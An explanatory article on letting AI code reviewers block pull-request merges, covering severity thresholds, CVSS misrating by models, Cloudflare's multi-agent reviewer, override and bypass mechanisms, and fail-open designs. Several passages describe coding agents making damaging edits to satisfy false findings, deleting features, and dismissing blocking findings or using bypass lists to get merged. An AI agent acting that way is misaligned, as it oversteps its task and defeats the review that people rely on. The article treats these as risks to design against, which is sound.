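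By the break-even formula, this is a good argument for blocking, because the more often authors ignore correct comments, the more flaws a block can get fixed. But people often ignore comments because so many of them are wrong. One interviewed developer said the first versions of the company's review bot were so noisy that people were going to ignore it. A team like that has a high *d* and a low *p*, and if it lets the noisy bot block merges, developers will probably learn to override the blocks too.

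Teams can get developers to read a model's advice without blocking merges on its verdict. Newman and colleagues recommend requiring developers to run an AI review before they submit a pull request. One engineering manager in their study asks his team to do this, then asks an AI on the server the same question to check whether they did. That would catch developers who skipped the review, but it would also flag those whose model missed the flaw the first time.

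### When a coding agent does the fixing

Most of the $200 in the example is the time people spend reading the finding, arguing about it and waiting. The cost could be much lower if a coding agent responds to the block instead, because the agent reads the finding, edits the code and pushes again, and the developer may not notice. If that takes $5 of computing and does no harm, the break-even point in the main example falls from 2.4% to about 0.06%, and almost any serious finding would justify a block.

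An agent can also do harm by complying with a false finding. If the model wrongly blocked the accounts department's tool, a person on the team would know that the open access is intended, but an agent might add an owner check. That change would pass the review and lock the accountants out of the invoices they work on. The tests will catch this only if one of them checks that an employee can open another person's invoice.

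In the small experiment on pull requests that needed no fixes, agents made unnecessary edits and sometimes deleted the new feature. If one false block in 20 leads to damage that costs $2,000 to find and repair, the average cost of a false block is $5 + $100 = $105, about half the cost of having a person deal with it. This cost is also harder to measure, because the damage appears later as an ordinary bug and nobody connects it with the security check.

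The agent doesn't always save people's time either. Developers in the interviews complained about relaying review comments back and forth with agents that failed to make the requested change. One said he could produce five pull requests a day, but responding to feedback and rerunning builds slowed him down.

OpenAI's figures also suggest that comments on an agent's code don't automatically lead to fixes. Authors made a change after 46% of the comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% on those written by people. Some of the other comments were presumably wrong, so leaving the code alone was right. An agent that has to clear a block also needs the option to leave the code alone. If it can reply that the finding is false and have a person settle the disagreement, it doesn't have to break the accounts tool to get its change merged.

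## Setting severity thresholds and promoting rules to blocking

A team can avoid many false blocks by letting only the most serious findings stop a merge, usually with a severity threshold such as "block on high or critical". But a severity label often mixes three things that determine whether a finding should block: how much harm the flaw would do, how sure the reviewer is that it exists, and whether this change introduced it.

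### Severity, certainty and novelty

The table shows four findings that a model might report while reviewing the invoice change.

| Finding | Harm if real | Certainty | New in this change? | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The endpoint has no owner check, and two similar endpoints have one | High | High | Yes | Block |
| The endpoint has no owner check, but the reviewer saw only these four lines | High | Low | Yes | Comment, or ask a person to look |
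| An old endpoint for delivery notes has no owner check | High | High | No | Report it separately |
| The new error page reveals which web framework the site uses | Low | High | Yes | Comment |

A threshold based on harm alone would block on each of the first three. Blocking on the delivery notes would delay the invoice feature without making anyone safer, because that flaw is already live.

Products differ in how far they separate severity, certainty and novelty. Anthropic puts "Pre-existing" on the same scale as "Important" and "Nit", so an old flaw gets no severity rating of its own. PRGuard blocks only on vulnerabilities it has confirmed, so blocking depends mostly on certainty. GitLab has separate settings for severity and novelty in its approval policies, plus a filter for findings marked as false positives.

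### Who decides how severe a flaw is

Security teams often rate flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which combines eight ratings into a score from 0 to 10. The ratings cover how an attacker gets in and what the attack does to the system and its data. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and 9.0 to 10.0 are critical.

The invoice flaw scores 6.5, or medium, under version 3.1 of the formula. An attacker can exploit it over the internet without special conditions or help from a victim, but needs an account. It exposes confidential data but doesn't let anyone change it. A team that blocks only "high or critical" findings would let the flaw merge even if the reviewer scored it correctly. To block it, the team would have to lower its threshold or define severity in terms of its own data.

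Models tend to rate vulnerabilities as more severe than they are. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models on 240 bug bounty reports. The best combination of model and prompt chose the right severity for 49.58% of the reports, while always answering "medium" would have been right for 39.17%. Every combination rated at least 45.4% of the reports too high. When the prompt included a worked example, no model correctly rated more than one of the 25 low-severity reports.

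The researchers traced the errors to three misreadings of the CVSS rules. Any one of them would move the invoice flaw from medium to high:

| How the model reads the invoice flaw | Score | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 6.5 | Medium |
| It treats a possible later attack, such as altering customers' records, as part of this flaw | 8.1 | High |
| It treats a large leak as an attack that crosses into a separate system | 7.7 | High |
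| It doesn't find the login check and assumes there is none | 7.5 | High |

A team with a high-or-critical threshold might therefore block the invoice flaw only because the model overrated it. Overrating would also push minor findings over the threshold. Feng and colleagues point out that a low score requires evidence that nothing worse is possible, which reports rarely contain.

That study's exact error rates don't carry over to pull request review, because most of its models were old ones, such as GPT-4o, and reviewers of pull requests usually choose a label directly instead of calculating a score. But a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, made the first mistake in a small follow-up test. The report described a website that let users change an account's email address without a password. The model gave it a score of 6.1, reasoning that an attacker could then reset the password and take over the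 account, which the reporter had never claimed. When the researchers put demonstrated effects and claimed consequences in separate fields, the model's score fell to 4.2. Two public databases disagreed even more, with scores of 8.1 and 3.5, so there may be no single correct score for a threshold to use.

A program can keep a model's severity label and score consistent by calculating both from the model's individual ratings, but it can't correct wrong ratings. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026) found that a small model's severity label matched its own score in only 37.0% of cases. When the researchers calculated the severity from the model's ratings instead, the share of correct severity levels rose from 20.8% to 43.5%, but the average error in the numerical score grew from 1.58 to 2.08 points.

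Conventional scanners avoid this variation by giving each kind of flaw a fixed severity. CodeQL, for example, uses the 75th percentile of CVSS scores for past vulnerabilities of the same type, according to GitHub's *CodeQL code scanning* (2021). A fixed severity can't depend on what the code handles, so a missing owner check would get the same severity on an endpoint for invoices as on one for lunch orders.

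A vendor can also change a rule's fixed severity without the team doing anything. GitHub's *CodeQL 2.25.2 adds Kotlin 2.3.20 support and other updates* (2026) lists new severity scores for two kinds of flaw in several languages. In Python, reflected cross-site scripting, where an attacker's code runs in another visitor's browser, went from medium (6.1) to high (7.8). Log injection, where an attacker writes false entries into a program's log, went from high to medium. GitHub deploys new CodeQL versions automatically on github.com, so a team that blocked on "high or higher" began blocking merges for reflected cross-site scripting and stopped blocking them for log injection.

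Another approach is to have a second model judge the first. *uReview* (Roy Choudhary, Mahajan and Bond, 2025) describes how Uber does this. One model writes comments on a change, and a second prompt gives each comment a confidence score. Uber sets the minimum score separately for each type of reviewer, programming language and category of comment. It then merges duplicates and drops categories that developers have rarely found useful. Engineers who rate the comments mark 75% of them as useful.

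The second model receives only what the first one reported, so it can remove a false finding but can't add one that the first model missed. It may also share the first model's mistakes. In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025) had several models rate more than 31,000 vulnerabilities and found that the models misjudged many of the same ones. Combining their answers helped only marginally. When the second model is given a persuasive finding, it is in much the same position as the models given persuasive bug reports, so it should probably check the code itself.

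### How Cloudflare's reviewer decides

Cloudflare published one of the more detailed accounts of how a working system turns severities into merge decisions. On a full review, up to seven specialist agents examine the change, and a coordinating model makes the decision. The security specialist looks for injections, ways around login or permission checks, passwords and keys in the code, weak cryptography, and missing checks on untrusted input. It also has a list of things not to flag:

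| Not to be flagged | Example on the billing website |
|---|---|
| Theoretical risks that need unlikely preconditions | An attack that works only if someone has already stolen the server's keys |
| Extra defenses where the main ones are adequate | A second owner check behind one that works |
| Problems in unchanged code that the change doesn't affect | The old endpoint for delivery notes |
| Suggestions to use a different library | Advice to replace the login package |

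Cloudflare's engineers consider this list the most valuable part of the prompt, because without it the model produced many speculative warnings that developers would learn to ignore. But the model must still use judgment to apply the list. If the website used long random codes instead of consecutive invoice numbers, an attacker would first have to obtain a code. The model might then dismiss the missing owner check as a theoretical risk, even though customers forward links and codes leak.

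The invoice change would go through these steps, assuming it is part of a larger change that gets a full review:

1. The security specialist finds the missing owner check and gives it one of three severities. "Critical" means that the flaw is exploitable or will cause an outage. "Warning" means a concrete risk or a measurable regression, and "suggestion" means an improvement worth considering. Any customer can exploit this flaw by changing a number, so it should be critical.
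2. The code quality specialist may report the same problem. The coordinator keeps one copy and puts it in the security section.
3. The coordinator drops findings that are speculative, trivial, false or contrary to the project's conventions. If it isn't sure, it reads the source code. Here it could open the receipts endpoint and confirm that similar code checks the owner.
4. The coordinator chooses a decision from the table below. One critical finding is enough to block.

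| What remains after filtering | Decision | Effect in GitLab |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only trivial suggestions | Approved | The system approves |
| Only suggestions | Approved with comments | The system approves |
| Some warnings, but no risk to production | Approved with comments | The system approves |
| Several warnings that suggest a pattern of risk | Minor issues | The system withdraws any earlier approval of its own |
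| Any critical finding, or a risk to production safety | Significant concerns | The system requests changes and blocks the merge |

Cloudflare says it deliberately leans toward approval, so an otherwise clean change with a single warning is still approved. This limits false blocks, but it makes the distinction between critical and warning very important. If the specialist called the missing owner check a "concrete risk" and the coordinator agreed that it was only a warning, the system could approve the invoice change with a comment. The author might reasonably take the approval more seriously than the comment.

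The same steps could wrongly block the accounts department's tool. Reading more code might not help the coordinator, because the code may not record that the open access is intended. At Cloudflare, a team could note this in `AGENTS.md`, a file for project-specific review instructions.

Between March 10 and April 9, 2026, the security specialist reported 11,985 findings:

| Severity | Findings | Share |
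|---|---|---|
| Critical | 484 | 4.0% |
| Warning | 5,685 | 47.4% |
| Suggestion | 5,816 | 48.5% |

These counts include duplicates, because each repeat review reports unfixed findings again. If every critical finding appeared in two reviews, the 484 would represent 242 flaws. Even if all 484 were different and in separate pull requests, they would affect only about 1% of the 48,095 that the system reviewed. Cloudflare doesn't report how many of the findings were correct.

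Security findings are also a small share of the findings that could block a merge. The code quality specialist reported 6,460 critical findings, about 13 times as many as the security specialist. Cloudflare states that the security specialist had the highest proportion of critical findings, at 4%, but its table lists 8.6% for code quality.

The table's rows also add up to only 145,207 findings, 13,896 fewer than the stated total of 159,103. The missing findings may come from the general reviewer that handles the smallest changes, which has no row in the table, but Cloudflare doesn't explain the gap.

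### Promoting a written standard

Cloudflare's second control relies less on a model's opinion of severity. The company keeps its engineering standards in a collection called the Codex, and each standard consists of statements that say what engineers SHOULD or MUST do. Reimann describes how a standard gains the power to block:

1. An employee proposes a standard. Increasingly large groups comment on it, and the person responsible for that area gives final approval.
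2. The standard is now "approved". The model reviewer can report violations, but only as advice.
3. After a separate decision, the standard becomes "enforced". If a change violates a MUST statement, the reviewer withholds approval or blocks the merge, depending on the severity. SHOULD statements remain advice.

The gap between approval and enforcement gives teams time to adapt their code. It also lets Cloudflare delay enforcement when a standard needs more work.

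Suppose the billing company adopted the statement "An endpoint that returns a customer's records MUST check that they belong to the caller." While the standard was only approved, the developer would see a comment on her invoice endpoint but could still merge. Once it was enforced, she would have to add the check before merging. The company would have already decided that this kind of flaw matters, so the model wouldn't have to infer that from a general definition of "critical". The model would still have to recognize the violation and judge its severity.

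An agent extracts each SHOULD or MUST statement into a structured record with an identifier that stays the same when someone edits the standard. This lets the company count violations of each statement over time and record exceptions to it. For example, the billing company could exempt the accounts tool from only the owner-check statement.

By the time Reimann wrote, the reviewer had flagged almost 230,000 violations and withheld approval over nearly 16,000 of them, about 7%. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Turns Engineering Standards Into an AI-Enforced Control System* also describes the 16,000 as withheld approvals, but Reimann's introduction calls them blocked merges. The two differ because one pull request can contain several violations, and withholding approval stops a merge only if the change needs that approval. The figures therefore show how often the reviewer did more than advise, but not how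 many merges it stopped. The violations are not all about security, since one MUST statement in Reimann's example requires engineers to document their APIs in a standard format.

### Narrowing what can block

A team can use different thresholds in different places. The billing company might block on medium findings in its `billing` folder, show owner-check findings as comments in the accounts tool, and never block changes to the help pages. Anthropic's reviewer accepts such instructions in `REVIEW.md`, for example to report a problem in the `scripts` folder only if it is severe and nearly certain. GitLab's policies can apply to particular projects and branches, with a different severity threshold for each type of scanner.

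Folder names are an imperfect guide to risk, however. Removing the owner check from `Invoice.find` in a shared file can expose invoices without any change to the `billing` folder. Shared code should therefore have a threshold at least as strict as that of the most sensitive code that uses it.

**Blocking only on new flaws.** Most established codebases contain old flaws, and a developer shouldn't have to fix all of them to merge a small change. GitLab compares the scan of a pull request with a scan of the code it branched from, and treats findings that appear only in the pull request as new. If an approver lets a new flaw merge, even by mistake, such as the one in the invoice endpoint, it becomes an existing flaw, and a policy that covers only new flaws ignores it from then on.

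This comparison works well for scanners that give the same result every time, but poorly for models. *The History Is the Detector* reports ten scans of the same version of Pillow, each of which produced 125 to 147 findings. A second scan added 32 findings on average that the first missed. A team that compared two such scans would see about 32 findings marked as new even if the pull request changed nothing.

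It is probably better to ask the model, in a single review, whether the change introduced the flaw, judging by what an attacker can newly do rather than by which lines are new. In the automation platform that Chen and colleagues studied, the unsafe lookup was old, but the pull request gave users a new way to reach it. A reviewer that labelled the lookup "pre-existing" would have let the vulnerability through, even though the label was accurate.

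**Moving rules to a linter.** A model shouldn't block merges over a rule that a linter can check mechanically. Roy Choudhary and colleagues recommend linters for simple patterns because they are accurate, reliable and cheap, and models for rules that depend on meaning, such as recognizing that an integer represents a duration.

A team can sometimes turn a rule that needs judgment into a mechanical one by changing how it writes code. The billing company could create a function called `find_for_customer`, which always checks the owner, and forbid endpoints from calling `Invoice.find` directly. A linter could then block the original four lines in milliseconds, with the same result every time. The accounts tool would need an exception, but the team could record it once. A model would still be useful for checking that `find_for_customer` verifies the owner correctly.

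A team can also let a finding block a merge only if it cites the code that proves it. Anthropic suggests instructing its reviewer to support claims about behavior with a file and line number rather than infer them from names. For the invoice flaw, the reviewer would have to cite both the unguarded lookup and the code that shows invoices are private. If it can't cite the second, it may be guessing that they are private, and its finding should remain a comment.

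A program can verify that the cited lines exist but not that they support the conclusion. In the business-intelligence platform, for example, the model cited a real but ineffective permission check and misinterpreted the code. A strict evidence rule can also make verdicts less stable, as it did for PRGuard.

In five repeated runs by Tal and colleagues, 80 of the 161 findings that the conventional scanner hadn't reported appeared only once, and 22 appeared in all five runs. Requiring two runs to agree would therefore remove many of these findings.

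But it would keep the false report of SQL injection in the function that only printed the command, because the models made that report in all 25 runs. They also reported another SQL injection in every run, and that one was probably a real flaw that the scanner had missed. A reviewer could tell the two apart by reading the function that received the command, but not by counting how often the models reported them.

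### From logging to comments to blocking

Semgrep's *Preventing Vulnerable Code From Merging Without Blocking Developers* (2026) explains how to move a scanner's findings from logging to comments to blocking. It suggests starting with only three to five kinds of finding that are serious and reliable, such as passwords in the code, and showing them as comments for two weeks before blocking merges on them. It advises against blocking on minor findings, style, or code used only for tests.

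A team can promote a rule-based scanner's rules to blocking one at a time, but a model reviewer may produce only free text and a severity. In that case, the team has to sort the model's findings into categories, as Uber does, or tie them to written standards, as Cloudflare does. The billing company could then make "missing owner check in a billing endpoint" blocking while other findings stay advisory.

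| Step | What to measure before the next step |
|---|---|
| Logging | How many findings would have blocked, and how many of them were right for the right reason |
| Comments | How many correct findings authors left unfixed, and why they rejected the others |
| Blocking a few categories | How often people overrule the block, how often they are right to, and how long sound changes wait |

During logging, someone should investigate each finding that would have blocked a merge, or a random sample if there are too many. Real flaws may be rare, so the team should also run the AI reviewer on old changes known to have introduced one. Otherwise the team could promote a check that never raises false alarms because it never finds anything. The category is ready to be posted as comments when its findings are right often enough that developers will keep reading them.

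The comment step shows how many more flaws blocking could prevent. Suppose the model posts 40 comments about missing owner checks and 30 are right. If authors fix 27 of those 30, blocking could have prevented at most 3 more flaws, while causing 10 false blocks. If they fix only 12, it could have prevented up to 18 more, with the same 10 false blocks. The team can use the break-even formula to weigh the prevented flaws against the false blocks.

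A model may not flag an unfixed flaw again on a second review, so one run without the comment doesn't show that the flaw was fixed. Uber reviews the final version of each change five times and counts a comment as addressed only if none of the five runs repeats it. By that measure, developers address about 65% of the comments.

Semgrep's data suggests that the benefit of blocking varies by organization. Among the organizations that fixed the most vulnerabilities, teams that used blocking fixed 55.9% of the findings covered by a blocking rule and 43.6% of the others. In the remaining organizations, the difference was only about 5%. Semgrep sells the blocking feature. Teams also tend to choose serious, easily fixed findings for blocking, so some of the difference would probably exist without it. Semgrep attributes the contrast between the groups to how prepared teams are to fix blocked findings.

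Two weeks may also be too short for a small team. A team with 1,000 pull requests a month would see about 460 in two weeks. Even if the check raised no false alarms on them, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.65% at 95% confidence, or six or seven false blocks per 1,000 pull requests. If only one in 1,000 has a missing owner check, most of the blocks could be wrong.

GitLab offers a step between commenting and blocking. In its "warn mode", a developer can bypass a policy violation by giving a reason, and GitLab records the bypass when the change merges. The team can use these reasons, which it would not get from silently ignored comments, to learn which findings are false and which ones developers consider too minor to fix.

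Uber introduced its reviewer to one team or one type of review at a time, and used measurements such as reported false positives to decide whether to go ahead with each release. A team should also be willing to move a category back to comments if its blocks turn out to be wrong. It should repeat the logging step when the model changes, because a new model may distinguish medium from high severity differently. Cloudflare can switch the model behind any of its reviewers from a central configuration, without changing the repositories that use it. After such a switch, code that previously passed could be blocked even though nobody changed the threshold.

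## Overrides, outages and who may let a blocked change through

Some blocks will be wrong, and some urgent fixes can't wait while people dispute a finding, so a blocking check needs authorized ways to bypass it. The table lists six, from narrowest to widest.

| Way past the block | Who can use it | What goes on record | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss one finding | Often anyone with write access, including the author | A reason, sometimes a comment | A minute, or a live flaw if the author is mistaken |
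| Accept the risk for a period | An approver the policy names | The approval | A known flaw stays live |
| Dismiss with a second person's approval | The author asks and a security manager decides | The request and the decision | Waiting, and the security team's time |
| Override the block on one pull request | A human reviewer or a named user | Who did it, and in some products why | Every finding on that pull request loses its force |
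| Standing bypass list | The people, teams and programs on it | Each bypass, unless the entry is exempt | Usually more rules than the model review |
| Switch the check off | Administrators | The change to the rule | Nothing gets checked until someone switches it back on |

### From one finding to the whole check

**Dismissing a finding.** On GitHub, anyone with write access can dismiss a code-scanning alert after choosing a reason, according to GitHub's *Triaging code scanning alerts in pull requests*. They can also add a comment, which GitHub keeps with the alert for later audits. When developers resolve a Copilot comment, they can mark it as "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect", but GitHub (2026) presents these answers as feedback for its product team.

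Dismissing a whole review that requests changes requires write access and a comment explaining why (GitHub, *Dismissing a pull request review*). Administrators can limit dismissals to chosen people, teams and apps. Since July 2026, they have been able to set that limit within a ruleset, a named group of merge rules (GitHub, *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets*, 2026).

Suppose the billing company wants to show the invoice page to a few trusted customers and decides to accept the risk of the missing owner check for 30 days. In GitLab, an approver can let the change merge, but a policy that covers only new flaws then no longer applies to this one, so the exception has no end date. The company can approximate one with another GitLab rule, which requires approval when a known vulnerability has been in the project for longer than a set time. On day 31, that rule would hold up every pull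 request it covers, even one that only edits the help pages, which is a nuisance but makes the flaw hard to forget.

A platform can require a second person to approve a dismissal. GitHub's *Delegated alert dismissal* describes a setting under which people with write access can only request a dismissal. An organization owner or security manager gets an email and approves or denies the request. Similarly, a GitLab policy can still require approval for a new finding after someone has dismissed it.

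Reviewing these requests takes up the security team's time. GitHub's *Enabling delegated alert dismissal for code scanning* warns of friction and advises having enough security managers to handle requests regularly. In the earlier example, a check with an 8% false-block rate wrongly blocked 79 of 1,000 pull requests. If each wrong block led to a 10-minute review, a security manager would spend about 13 hours on them. With a 1% false-block rate, the 10 wrong blocks would take less than two hours.

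CodeRabbit can enforce a team's own conditions, called pre-merge checks. If failed checks block a pull request, a person can tick a box to ignore them for that pull request only. CodeRabbit then marks the checks as ignored and records who ignored them. A setting that is off by default limits this override to requested reviewers and excludes the author. In GitLab, users named in a policy can bypass it by typing a reason, which GitLab records in an audit log.

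Each ruleset on GitHub can have a standing list of people, teams and apps that may bypass it. GitHub (2026) has allowed individual users on the list since May. Those set to "Always allow" can also push straight to the main branch, while those set to "For pull requests only" must still open a pull request, which leaves a record (GitHub, *Creating rulesets for a repository*).

Someone with bypass permission normally has to choose to bypass the rules each time, and GitHub logs it prominently. *New ruleset bypass type* (GitHub, 2025) describes an "exempt" entry, introduced for trusted automation, that skips the rules silently. An exemption is therefore a poor choice for anything that writes application code.

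A bypass can also skip more than the team intended. CodeNote's *Can GitHub CODEOWNERS Bypass and Merge Queue Coexist?* describes a test in which an account with bypass permission under GitHub's older branch protection merged directly and skipped the merge queue. Each ruleset has its own bypass list, so a team that puts the model review in a separate ruleset can let the on-call engineer skip a wrong security finding without also skipping the tests.

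GitLab can waive a policy for particular branches too. An example in GitLab's *Exceptions and bypass in MR approval policies* exempts any branch whose name starts with `release/` when it merges into the main branch. Unless the team controls who can create such branches, a developer could presumably avoid the policy by giving a branch that prefix.

A GitHub administrator can switch the check off by setting its ruleset to "Disabled", and switch it back on later. This is the quickest remedy when the reviewer blocks everybody, but it also removes the rule from changes unrelated to the emergency, and someone has to remember to restore it.

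### What Cloudflare's 0.6% measures

At Cloudflare, if a human reviewer comments "break glass" on a pull request, the system approves it regardless of what the model found. Engineers did this 288 times in 30 days, which Cloudflare calculates as 0.6% of the 48,095 pull requests the system reviewed.

The model didn't block most of the other 99.4% of pull requests, so engineers had nothing to override, and the figure isn't an acceptance rate. Cloudflare doesn't publish how many pull requests the model did block, but its table of findings allows a rough guess. The table lists 7,425 critical findings, and under Cloudflare's rules one is enough for a block.

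- If every critical finding was in a different pull request, the 288 overrides would amount to 3.9% of blocked pull requests.
- If there were four for each blocked pull request, counting repeats from later reviews, there would be about 1,856 blocked pull requests and the rate would be 15.5%.

Neither figure is reliable. The table omits 13,896 findings, and the coordinating model can block a change without a critical finding if it flags a risk to production. The 288 may also include cases with no verdict to override, because the system looks for the override comment before the review starts. Engineers can use that comment to ship a hotfix or get past an outage at a model provider.

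The override count also leaves out people who got past a block by replying "won't fix" or "acknowledged", either of which closes a finding. Replying is easier than using a break-glass override, which requires a human reviewer.

A more informative denominator would be the number of pull requests that the model blocked at least once, with a record of how each block ended. Here is an invented example with 1,000 blocked pull requests:

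| How the block ended | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| The author fixed the reported flaw | 700 |
| A reply closed the finding and the change merged without a fix | 200 |
| Someone used the emergency override | 60 |
| The author abandoned the change | 40 |

Of the 1,000 blocked pull requests, 6% were overridden, but 26% merged without a fix. If the 1,000 came from a total of 48,095 pull requests, a report in Cloudflare's style would put the override rate at 0.1%, because it would count overrides as a share of all pull requests. Even the 26% doesn't measure false blocks, since some of those 260 findings may have been right.

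### Authors and agents who close their own findings

There is a good case for letting an author close a finding alone, because the author may know things that nobody wrote down for the model to read. The developer of the accounts department's tool, for example, knows that every employee may read every invoice. But the developer who wrote the billing endpoint never considered that a customer might change the number in the address bar, so she might dismiss a correct finding in good faith.

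AI reviewers differ in how they handle an author's objections. Replies don't affect Claude Code Review. Anthropic tells developers to fix the code and push instead, and the next review closes the thread if the problem is gone. Cloudflare's reviewer accepts "won't fix" without any reasons, but it may reply to a reasoned objection with a counterargument.

Cloudflare's repeat reviews leave a finding closed once a person has resolved it, unless the problem has become materially worse. Developers don't have to dispute the same finding after every push, but a mistaken dismissal also carries over to later versions of the code. Approvals, in contrast, don't carry over on GitHub, which dismisses Copilot's approval when someone pushes new commits, as it does a human reviewer's.

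If a team turns off CodeRabbit's `allow_author_approval` setting, authors can't close all of the tool's findings with one command, and they can't turn the setting back on by editing the configuration in their own branches. The setting covers only such commands, though, and CodeRabbit notes that resolving the threads one at a time can still lead to an automatic approval once the other requirements pass. To keep authors from clearing a block alone, the team also needs to require a human approval.

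Coding agents make this harder. GitHub doesn't let its Copilot cloud agent approve or merge a pull request, and it doesn't let the person who requested the work approve it either. If the repository requires approvals, another reviewer has to approve the work, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*.

Those rules cover approvals, but an agent may not need one to clear a finding. Anyone with write access can dismiss a code-scanning alert, and an agent needs write access to push its fixes. GitHub's *Resolving a block on your pull request* says that write access is also enough to dismiss a Code Quality finding that blocks a merge. An agent that uses the developer's account can do whatever she can, and the records will show her name.

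An agent may also be added to the bypass list for an unrelated reason. Copilot's agent can't sign commits, so GitHub disables it in repositories that require signatures. GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets* (2025) offers a bypass as the solution. If the ruleset that requires signatures also requires the model review, the agent can bypass both.

For most code, it seems reasonable to let a human author dismiss a finding with a written reason, as long as someone later checks a sample of these dismissals. In payment code, or anywhere a leak would be expensive, a second person should decide. An agent should be able to dispute any finding but not close a blocking one alone, because an agent told to get a change merged has an obvious reason to dismiss the finding instead of fixing the code. On GitHub, that means giving the agent its own account and turning on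 delegated dismissal. That setting covers alerts but not ordinary review comments, so the model's findings would have to arrive as alerts.

### When the review itself fails

A review can crash, time out, or never start. A check that fails open lets the change merge anyway, and one that fails closed holds it. Teams often inherit one of these behaviors from a product without choosing it.

| Tool | What goes wrong | What happens to the merge |
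|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Review | An error or a timeout | It can go ahead; the check ends neutral |
| Claude Code Review | The organization reaches its monthly spending cap | It can go ahead; a comment says that the service skipped the review |
| Semgrep | An internal error | It can go ahead; the scan reports success |
| CodeRabbit with Automatic Approvals | A failed, cancelled or rate-limited review | CodeRabbit gives no approval |
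| GitHub required check | The check never reports | It waits |
| GitLab approval policy | A scan is missing or GitLab can't evaluate a rule | It waits for a person's approval |

Claude Code Review doesn't retry after a failure, so someone has to request another review, or push again if the service reviews every push. Reaching a spending cap leaves more changes unreviewed than a single crash does. If an organization reaches its cap on the 24th of a 30-day month and nobody raises it, about a fifth of the month's changes can merge without a review.

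Semgrep exits with code 1 when it has a blocking finding and with 0 when the scanner itself breaks, which a CI service normally treats as a pass. By contrast, a required check that never reports stays pending, and GitHub holds every merge that depends on it. A team that writes its own script to read Claude's findings could cause this by accident if the script waits without a time limit for a review that the spending cap has prevented.

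Cloudflare tries to keep failures from reaching the merge at all:

1. The system stops any specialist agent that produces no output for 60 seconds.
2. It gives each specialist five minutes, or ten for code quality, and the whole group 25 minutes.
3. If a model is overloaded, the system switches to an older model from the same family. After two minutes it sends one test request to see whether the first model has recovered.
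4. If a whole provider fails, an engineer can disable it centrally, and running reviews switch to other providers within five seconds.

The older model helps when the newer one is overloaded, but both may go down if the whole provider fails, which is why the central switch matters. Using another model also won't help when a pull request is too large for the model to read.

Some reviews failed because engineers cancelled them when they looked frozen, although the model was still working. Cloudflare almost eliminated the problem by printing a message every 30 seconds saying that the model was thinking.

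A system like this still needs a rule for incomplete reviews. If the security specialist times out and the other six agents find nothing, an approval would be weak evidence that the invoice endpoint is safe.

### Choosing between open, closed and a human reviewer

The choice depends on what the missed review would have been worth. Using the assumptions from the earlier examples, 1% of changes contain a vulnerability, the model catches 78% of those, and authors fix 90% of the flaws that it blocks. The expected loss from merging one change without a review is then:

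0.01 × 0.78 × 0.9 × *L*

*L* is again the loss that a fix avoids. The table shows how long it is worth waiting for the reviewer to recover, assuming that each hour of delay costs $25 per pull request (an invented figure).

| Kind of code | Loss avoided by fixing a flaw (*L*) | Expected loss per unreviewed change | Longest worthwhile wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internal tool | $500 | $3.50 | 8 minutes |
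| Customer-facing page | $20,000 | $140 | 5.6 hours |
| Payment code | $200,000 | $1,404 | 56 hours |

An ordinary repository should therefore fail open after a short wait, and payment code should usually fail closed. The calculation leaves out a few things that favor failing closed. The check is more likely to fail on very large changes, which can exceed a model's limits and are also harder for people to read. CodeRabbit, for instance, skips pull requests with too many files, and a team can set it to approve them anyway. An author who knows that the check fails open could also bypass it by making a change too large for it to review or by canceling the job.

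When a check fails closed, an outage can hold up a repair to a payment system that is losing money. People will then look for the widest bypass available, and someone may switch off the whole ruleset.

A third choice is to let a person's approval replace the failed review. GitLab calls its default for policies it can't evaluate "closed", but in practice the change waits for a person to approve it rather than for the scanner. On GitHub, a team could write a script that passes if the model has reviewed the latest commit and found nothing serious, or if someone from the security team has approved that commit.

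The person has to know what to look for. A colleague had already approved the invoice endpoint without noticing the flaw, so another routine approval would add little. Suppose a security engineer takes half an hour, at a cost of $50, and catches half of the flaws the model would have. For payment code, merging after that review has an expected cost of $752, which is the engineer's $50 plus half of the $1,404. If delaying a routine change costs $25 an hour, waiting for the model is cheaper for up to 30 hours. For an urgent repair, where each hour of delay might cost $1,000, calling the engineer is cheaper if the wait would exceed 45 minutes.

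When a change merges without a review, the team can still run one afterwards. A late review can't prevent a flaw from going live, but it can shorten the time customers are exposed to it.

### Records for judging the check

To decide whether a blocking check is worth keeping, a team needs to know what happened after each block and each failed review.

| Record | What to write down | What it helps decide |
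|---|---|---|
| Overrides and dismissals | Who, when, which finding, and whether it was false, accepted, urgent or caused by an outage | Whether to correct the reviewer, the threshold or the service |
| Blocks later confirmed | Someone other than the author investigates a sample, including findings that authors fixed | How many blocks were right, and for the right reason |
| Time lost | The delay the block caused, apart from the time spent fixing a real flaw | What a false block costs |
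| Flaws found after an override | The original finding and the reason for letting the change through | Whether people override too easily |
| Merges without a review | The cause of the failure and the result of any later review | Whether to keep failing open |

GitHub's *Managing rulesets for repositories in your organization* describes a log of actions that passed, failed or bypassed a ruleset, a chart of the repositories with the most bypasses, and a spreadsheet export. GitHub's *Rule insights dashboard* (2026) describes a preview feature that shows which accounts bypass rules most often.

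A count of bypasses has the same gap as Cloudflare's 0.6%, though. After an author dismisses an alert or resolves a comment, the rule has nothing left to block, so the merge should appear as a pass. The team needs to combine the bypass log with the dismissals, and even the combined count will miss anything an exempt account merged.

The reasons authors give for dismissing findings also need checking. If authors dismissed 35 findings as false and a security engineer finds that 7 were real, a fifth of the dismissals let a flaw through, which would be a reason to require a second person's approval for that kind of finding. If all 35 were false, it would be better to correct the reviewer's instructions or make the category advisory again.

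Flaws found after an override are the hardest to count, because they may take a long time to surface. GitLab's vulnerability report shows when a flaw entered through a bypassed warn-mode policy. GitHub's ruleset history goes back only 180 days. If a customer reports the invoice flaw a year after the merge, the team may be unable to tell from that history whether someone had switched off the check on the day of the merge. The team should therefore export these records and keep them longer.

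## Letting the model approve changes

Some companies now let a pull request merge without a human reviewer if a model approves it. If the model refuses, a person reviews the change as before. This reverses the role of a blocking check, because the model's decision can remove a safeguard but can't stop a change from merging.

### How the errors change

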